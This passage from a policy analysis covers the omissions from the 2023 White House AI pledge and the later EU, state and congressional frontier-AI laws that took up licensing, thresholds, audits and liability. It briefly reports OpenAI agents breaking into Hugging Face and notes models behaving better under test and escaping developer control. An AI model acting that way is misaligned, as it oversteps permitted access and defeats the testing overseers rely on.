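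Governments were short of expertise too. The Bletchley roundtable on developers called for standardized benchmarks from trusted outside bodies. Its summary gave as examples the British and American AI Safety Institutes, which the two governments had only recently announced.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave a careful version of this argument in *From Principles to Rules*. They assumed that many safety practices were still new, that regulators had limited expertise and access to information, and that developers were best placed to invent better practices. They argued that in those conditions, detailed rules can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

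But they did not conclude that governments should wait. Because the science was immature, they recommended that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow broad safety principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently build regulators' capacity. The rules would probably become more specific over time. They also opposed relying on self-regulation, because market incentives would probably push companies to spend too little on safety, and because some harms could cost more than a developer could pay.

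The companies promised red-teaming while agreeing that much work on it remained, so a practice did not need mature methods to be included in the pledge. They could have made a similar promise about audits. Immature methods better explain why the pledge sets no pass mark than why no company promised to give auditors access.

The state of evaluation science explains even less about why compute thresholds were left out. Compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. But Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a usable threshold, 10^26 operations, in July 2023, and the President's executive order used the same figure three months after the pledge. The explanation also fails for whistleblower protections, which don't depend on evaluation science.

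### Merit

AI was changing quickly in 2023, and detailed rules written that summer might have locked the wrong practices into law. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation defended the pledge on these grounds, arguing in ITIF's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that governments and companies can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws and regulations.

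Regulation can also shield from competition the large companies it is meant to control. In July 2023 the Associated Press reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared the rules under discussion would help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because start-ups could not afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged a similar danger in their proposal.

According to the profile of Reed, economic policy officials in the administration also worried that other countries would adopt rules, partly inspired by American ones, that would smother US companies. Buchanan later said that the administration had deliberately taken "a light touch". In his view, safety standards, which are usually not regulations, help a technology develop faster, as they did with railways and aviation. The comparison only partly supports his case, because governments eventually wrote binding safety rules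 for both industries.

None of these people was explaining why a particular proposal was missing from the pledge. Castro and Omaar's argument favours voluntary measures over laws, but a promise to hire an auditor would also have been voluntary. The argument about large incumbents also applies to the pledge. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms could shape the commitments to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. Zients and Reed were publicly asking for more regulation, which would be odd if they had rejected binding rules in general. They may still have disliked one or two of the five proposals, so the case for merit has to be made for each proposal separately.

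### What each explanation predicts

Since the negotiations reveal so little about motives, later events may be a better test. If the limits of a pledge were the main obstacle, legislatures should have taken up the omitted proposals without much resistance from the companies, and companies should have voluntarily adopted the parts that needed no law. If the obstacle was getting the companies' consent, the same companies should have fought or weakened bills containing the proposals, especially where the duties were expensive. If the proposals weren't ready, each should have been adopted as the necessary standards and institutions developed. If the proposals lacked merit, people with no financial stake should also reject them, or laws adopting them should work badly.

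Some evidence fits more than one explanation. A company that lobbies against a bill may be protecting its profits, or it may have a good argument. If it also opposes a version that meets its stated objection, profit is the more likely motive. A company can also call a standard immature because it would rather not meet it, and that claim is less convincing if the company does nothing to improve the standard.

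The table applies the four explanations to each proposal. Each cell shows what one would expect to find if that explanation were the main reason for the omission, or where the explanation fits badly.

| Proposal | Limits of a pledge | Company consent | Readiness | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Good fit. Only a government can issue or refuse a permit, so the idea appears in bills and not in company policies | Companies oppose licensing bills, or back only versions that suit them | Licensing arrives once a regulator has staff and a standard for release | Critics with no stake reject it, and lawmakers drop it on those grounds |
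| Compute threshold | Poor fit. A company could choose a figure for extra testing by itself | Companies accept a figure that triggers light duties and resist one that triggers heavy duties | Lawmakers wait for a better measure of risk, or use compute as a stopgap | Thresholds cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones |
| Mandatory independent audit | Partial fit. Only a law can bind every developer, but any company could hire an auditor | Companies prefer auditors they choose and access they control | Audits spread as standards and qualified auditors appear | Audits cost a lot and find little that companies' own tests missed |
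| Whistleblower protection | Partial fit. Only a law can create the right, but any company could promise not to retaliate | Companies keep terms that discourage staff from speaking out until someone forces a change | Poor fit. Protection needs no new test methods, so it should come early | Existing employment law already protects people who report AI dangers |
| Liability | Good fit for new legal claims, though a company could offer compensation by contract | Companies oppose it strongly, because the possible cost has no fixed limit | Lawmakers wait until courts can judge what counts as reasonable care | Ordinary law already compensates victims, and stricter rules deter useful products |

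Whistleblower protection may be the most revealing omission. A company could have promised not to retaliate against whistleblowers without a new law, an agreed test or the cooperation of its rivals, so only consent and merit seem to remain as explanations. But even the 2023 expert survey left whistleblower protection off its list of practices, and some of the people drafting commitments that summer may not have thought of it.

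## The laws and bills that took up the omitted ideas

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted some of the omitted proposals. Congress had not, although members of both parties had drafted bills on frontier AI, some of which would override the state laws. Companies and politicians took public positions on many of these measures, and those positions help to test the four explanations.

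### The European Union

The EU began work on its AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House pledge, but lawmakers added most of its rules for general-purpose models during later negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for these models began a year later. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has this risk, a tenth of the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

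The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power to fine.

A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework, much as the Seoul commitments did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

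Meta refused to sign the code, but the other companies could sign without it, and Meta still had to obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. In Washington in 2023, a company's refusal could have amounted to a veto.

### Why California's first bill failed and its second passed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

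OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

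The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". But he rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to the federal government, and he asked a group of experts to help the state develop a better approach.

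The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group's leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047. They endorsed no bill but favoured public disclosure of safety practices, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. They also saw a use for compute thresholds, preferably combined with other measures.

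Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

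Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 do not fully explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, and its revenue test narrows the main duties to even fewer companies. If concentrating on the biggest developers had been the decisive flaw, he should have rejected SB 53 too. The bills differed more in what they required of companies. SB 1047 would have made it unlawful to release a model that was too dangerous, while SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage danger and to follow what they publish.

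The lighter duties also made the bill easier for companies to accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by complying with European or federal arrangements. OpenAI and Meta both responded favourably after he signed the law.

This pattern supports the consent explanation, but Newsom may also have believed that the first bill was premature. The history of the audit requirement is harder to reconcile with that belief. Legislators removed the requirement from SB 53 even though the expert group favoured third-party assessment and audits would not have been required until 2030, leaving more than four years for auditors and standards to develop.

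### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in early 2026. The amendments removed the release ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law resembles SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general will enforce it.

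In both states, then, a governor refused to accept a rule against releasing dangerous models but accepted a duty to publish a safety framework.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reported that the act had broad support among legislators and requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, which neither California nor New York does. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that he said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling, which he blamed on special interests.

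Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the three laws share the 10^26 threshold and broadly similar definitions of catastrophic risk, and that all three require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York and Illinois both allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

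### The Great American AI Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Two Democrats and two Republicans joined them. A discussion draft is a text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

Much of the draft resembles the state laws. It covers developers with revenue above $50 million that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Those larger developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private auditor, within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. Federal and state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation, counting each day as a separate violation.

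A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million under the draft. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless thought the federal penalties might be more lenient than the states', because state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. The difference would matter only if courts found several violations on the same day.

### The FRONTIER Act and its three tiers

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, which grew out of the frontier provisions of the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, with developers in each tier also subject to the duties of the tiers below.

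| Tier | Which companies | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual compliance audit |
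| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an IVO to assess continuously whether the company is controlling catastrophic risk adequately |

The figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Counting spending matters for young companies. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales can train a very capable model while staying below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but it would reach the second federal tier once it had spent $1 billion and earned more than $50 million. A laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

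Fewer companies would need an IVO than under the June draft, because the requirement now starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years. The bill is tougher in another respect, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty per violation per day would be $10 million for breaching such an order and $1 million for most other violations. The US attorney general would handle enforcement, alongside any state attorneys general who opted in.

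The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted new provisions on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The bill had not become law by December.

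### The Senate draft and the new Congress

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) negotiated a separate bill but published no text. Most of what is known about it comes from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Reuters reporting.

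The bill would have applied to the most capable models, which among American companies Reuters attributed to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers would have had a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. The government could also have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged the decision in federal court.

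The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify models. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that election. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is running to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats have not agreed on a procedure for writing such a law, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

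Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 expire with the current Congress, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. President Trump can also veto what the new majorities pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that the possibility of a veto gives Congress a reason to choose light rules aimed at the main concerns, because the administration has resisted heavier ones.

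### One national rule or many state rules

The most persistent dispute about these federal bills is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried other routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three of them:

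- An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money.
- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement suggesting that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict.

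None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law in this way. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, so no court settled the question there.

The two House texts would settle the question of state preemption by statute. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws. But Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan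 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have preempted a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Development is hard to isolate as a subject of regulation. For example, a state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to children, but if complying meant retraining the chatbot's model, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating development.

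The FRONTIER Act's clause covers a narrower range of subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. They could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to reach existing statutes, since the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. Whistleblower protection is not among the listed subjects, so those parts of the California and Illinois laws would apparently survive.

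Supporters of a single standard argue that a developer releases the same model nationwide and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office argues that the federal government can run frontier oversight better than the states, which would keep a role in enforcement. The bill also contains provisions that no state law has, including licensed verification organizations and emergency orders.

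Opponents worry about the limits on states. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft made federal rules a maximum standard instead of a minimum and stopped states from responding to new harms while the technology was changing quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected people too little to justify displacing state safeguards. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to add further requirements.

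The patchwork argument is weaker for now than the phrase suggests, because only three states have comparable frontier laws, and a developer that reported incidents within 72 hours and commissioned the Illinois audit would satisfy much of what all three require. The argument would become stronger if more states wrote their own definitions and deadlines. The case against federal preemption also depends mainly on what happens later, since the FRONTIER Act is at least as demanding as the state laws on audits. If Congress passed a statute and then failed to update it, states would be unable to strengthen their own rules in these areas. A federal ceiling would prevent improvements like the audits Illinois added less than a year after California had left them out.

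Trahan has since moved towards the opponents. On 19 November she published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would remove the ceiling, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. A state might require faster incident reports but less thorough audits. It would also give companies less of the uniformity that had been a main argument for the bill.

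### Britain waits for international principles

Britain still has no statute on frontier AI. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, and in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill.

In a statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, human oversight and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

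Agreeing an international compact before passing a law has an advantage for a country with few frontier developers, because companies are more likely to follow rules that several large markets share. But an agreement between governments alone would not bind companies. If Parliament waits for the compact, the British government will still depend on the companies' cooperation for most of the checks it listed in 2023.

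### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Companies covered | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | State attorney general | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 |
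| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | State attorney general | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; audits only for large ones | State attorney general | $3 million for repeat violations | Signed, 6 July 2026 |
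| Great American AI Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | Federal and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers, starting at 10^26 FLOP | Federal and participating state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Introduced, not passed |
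| Senate draft | Developers of the most capable models | Federal government; details unsettled | None reported | Talks stalled in September; no text published |

Lawmakers have taken up some of the five proposals far more than others. All three state laws and the EU law use a compute threshold, but none of the four requires a developer to get a permit before training or releasing a model. In the table below, "no" under liability means the measure gives injured people no new claim for compensation, even if a government can collect fines.

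| Instrument | Licensing | Compute threshold | Mandatory independent audit | Whistleblower protection | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No permit; the Commission can restrict a model | 10^25 FLOP | Partial; the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | Yes, through EU whistleblower law | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | No permit; ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | 10^26 FLOP, plus training cost | Yes | Yes | Partial; a duty of reasonable care that the state could enforce |
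| California SB 53 | No | 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | 10^26 FLOP | Yes, by licensed IVOs | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No permit; emergency orders can stop a model | 10^26 FLOP | Yes; licensed IVOs for the largest developers | No | No |
| Senate draft | No permit reported; power to block releases | None reported | Unsettled; senators disagreed over who should test | None reported | Partial; a duty of care, with no reported right to compensation |

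## Licensing of frontier AI development and release

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress to introduce licensing, and Microsoft's president soon made a similar request. Two senators later included licensing in their plan for an AI law. None of these proposals led to a licensing requirement.

### The 2023 design

A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a frontier model widely. Anderljung and colleagues left most of the detail to a later standard-setting process, but they sketched how the results of a risk assessment could determine what happens to a model:

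- If the model almost certainly poses no severe risk, it needs no extra restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer limits who can obtain the weights and watches for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer checks who its customers are, forbids certain applications and restricts fine-tuning.
- If the developer cannot confidently control a severe risk, it keeps the model unreleased, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

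A licensing authority that adopted one proposed scheme would refuse a licence only in extreme cases, such as an assistant that can design new pathogens and order their manufacture by itself. It would grant other licences with or without conditions.

A company would need a development licence before training a frontier model. The licence might require it to assess risks, protect against theft, and keep a register of safety incidents. It could cover either a particular activity or the whole company. The proposal suggests that governments subsidize smaller developers so that these duties don't shut them out. The regulator would be able to revoke a licence, a power similar to the one financial regulators have over banks.

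Licensing would cover training as well as deployment because a model can do harm before its release, when a deployment licence would not yet apply. Someone may steal or leak the model. Its developer may already be using it internally or letting paid testers try it, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be sold, because the company would rather use them to develop other products.

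Anderljung and colleagues argued that licences were warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified.

### Drugs, aircraft and dangerous pathogens

Medicines are the best known of the licensed products to which frontier AI has been compared. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what makes drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work and whether frontier AI has the same features.

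In their account, the FDA's power comes from combining compulsory tests with a veto. A drug company runs more tests than it otherwise would because it needs approval, and it tries to keep the regulator's trust because it will want approval for its next drug too. An AI developer that regularly releases new models would have a similar incentive.

Other features of drug approval are harder to reproduce. A drug is a particular molecule, but developers and their customers can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new software, so it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product. Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur in trials. The worst harms from AI have not happened, so nobody has comparable statistics, and testers may fail to imagine the right scenario. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that financial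 regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its requirements. Carpenter and Ezell cited a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

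The case for a development licence is stronger for AI than for drugs because a thief could copy and use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials is usually shelved and does no harm.

Anderljung and colleagues compared development licences with the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone can test them. Governments do sometimes regulate research as well as finished products. The comparison is limited, however, because a test flight takes place in a known location and its failures are easy to see, while a stolen model could spread without its developer noticing.

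Dangerous pathogens are a closer match, since merely possessing them creates a risk. Most people in the United States who hold, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. But the government lists these substances in advance. A developer starting a training run does not know whether the finished model will be dangerous, so a regulator would need some other way to decide which runs require a licence.

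### Support from companies and senators

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licences and enforce safety standards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument soon afterwards. Microsoft's blueprint for AI regulation proposed licences for large models and the data centres that host them, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues noted in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024).

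Licensing also had support outside the companies. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, called for a licensing regime that would stop people from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Anderljung and colleagues cited two US polls on requiring a regulator's approval before certain AI systems are released. Support was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in the later poll.

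Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their framework for an AI law in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license companies that wanted to deploy advanced general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. To qualify, a company would give the body information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and data, and report harmful incidents. The body could also audit the company.

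Six days after the White House pledge, another bipartisan pair, Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, announced a bill to license dominant technology platforms, including providers of generative AI. Whether a platform needed a licence would depend on its user numbers and sales, not on how dangerous its models were. Congress has enacted neither plan.

At least two of the seven original signatories had publicly asked for licensing, which complicates the claim that companies kept it out of the pledge. But an executive could sincerely want a licensing law and still refuse to promise to hold back new models until an outside body approved them. Supporting a future law would require little of a company at first, because Congress would have to create the agency and the agency would have to write its standards, and the company could lobby over both. The law would also apply to the company's rivals,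 whereas the promise would have taken effect immediately and only for the companies that signed.

The pledge also needed the agreement of companies that had not asked for licensing. Meta had a particular reason to object, because it could not have recalled its downloadable models if it had lost a licence.

OpenAI's later behaviour leaves its motives unclear. It objected to California's SB 1047 on the grounds that such rules should be federal, which was consistent with Altman's request to Congress. But Congress had passed no such rules, so OpenAI's position also meant that it would not be subject to any.

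Altman's testimony better illustrates the limits of voluntary commitments, because he asked for a public agency, which companies could not have created by signing a pledge.

### Enforcement, competition and open models

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing in June 2023, a month before the pledge. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. Monitoring would become harder as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

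They also gave the example of Falcon, one of the most capable open language models at the time, which took 384 Nvidia chips 60 days to train. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million, noting that bulk buyers usually pay less. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most before too many people could afford to train models of any given capability.

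A few years could still be useful if governments used them to prepare defences. Enforcement may also be easier at the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell observed that frontier models were becoming more expensive to train, and that cloud providers might notice such large training runs even if a developer did not report them. But a licence that covered only the newest models would miss cheaper ones that later acquired the same dangerous capabilities, and covering those as well would need much more surveillance.

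Kapoor and Narayanan's second objection was that licensing would leave a few large companies in control of advanced AI. If thousands of applications relied on one model, they would share its security flaws. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, they might all reject the same person. The companies could also gain more influence over policy by dismissing their critics as uninformed outsiders.

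These two objections are in some tension, since a law that governments could not enforce would exclude few competitors. Both could still be partly true if honest start-ups obeyed the law and malicious developers did not.

Anderljung and colleagues' answer to this danger included subsidies for smaller developers. Most start-ups would also have stayed below their suggested compute threshold because of the cost of reaching it. A harder problem for supporters is that the concentration critics fear could make a licensing system easier to run. Carpenter and Ezell thought that approval regulation may depend partly on having few enough firms for a regulator to observe.

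The conflict is more direct for open models. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that a wide range of academics, companies and non-profit groups would find more problems than a few licensed developers would. Guha and colleagues warned that registration burdens on open research could slow public understanding of AI. A licence would be a heavier burden than registration. But a regulator can tell a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the decision before release may be the only one that matters for an open model. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that open models carried risks and needed guardrails, but did not specify them.

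### Standards, expertise and legal limits

A licensing authority also needs a test that a model can pass or fail. Guha and colleagues thought such a test would be especially difficult to design for general-purpose models. Safety officials can base car crash tests on real accidents because they know how people use cars, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what people will do with it. Developers also update models frequently, so a regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to require a new licence.

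Guha and colleagues also questioned whether regulators would choose the right risks. In 2023 a widely reported study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots could point students towards pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and argued that controlling laboratories and materials might reduce the danger more than controlling language models.

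The licence that Anderljung and colleagues described would avoid part of this problem, because the authority would look for a short list of severe dangers rather than judge a model's performance in every possible use. They also recommended comparing the model with information already available elsewhere. But they acknowledged that evaluation methods were immature, and without reliable tests an authority might approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one.

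The regulator would also need skilled staff. Carpenter and Ezell noted that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nothing comparable existed for frontier AI. A regulator that knew much less than the companies could end up relying on them for its judgments. Anderljung and colleagues suggested drawing on independent experts, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before joining a company they had regulated.

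Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favoured measures that demanded less of the government, recommending incident reports and outside audits with government oversight. The policy brief warned that a single powerful AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies.

Schuett and colleagues were more optimistic about what a regulator with limited expertise could do. They assumed that regulators would be better at judging whether a company's practices were adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, a licensing authority could begin by examining each developer's own argument that its model was safe. The authority would need less technical knowledge to do this than to design the tests itself, but still enough to recognize a bad argument.

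US law would probably permit some form of licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs but would not rule out regulation. The government would also have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because officials must follow fair procedures before taking such an interest away. These requirements limit how Congress could write a licensing law but do not explain why it hasn't done so.

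### Emergency orders instead of permits

The doubts about standards and expertise and the companies' opposition to SB 1047 are plausible reasons why the state laws contain no permit requirement. The limits of a voluntary pledge cannot explain the omission, since legislatures have the power to create a licensing authority.

Even groups that want strict federal rules have focused on measures other than licensing. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for more examination of models before deployment, and for binding standards and audits, but not for licensing. They called these requests a minimum, so some of them may also support licensing.

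Some of a licensing authority's power has reappeared in the emergency orders that the commerce secretary could issue under the FRONTIER Act. An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve one of the following:

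- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

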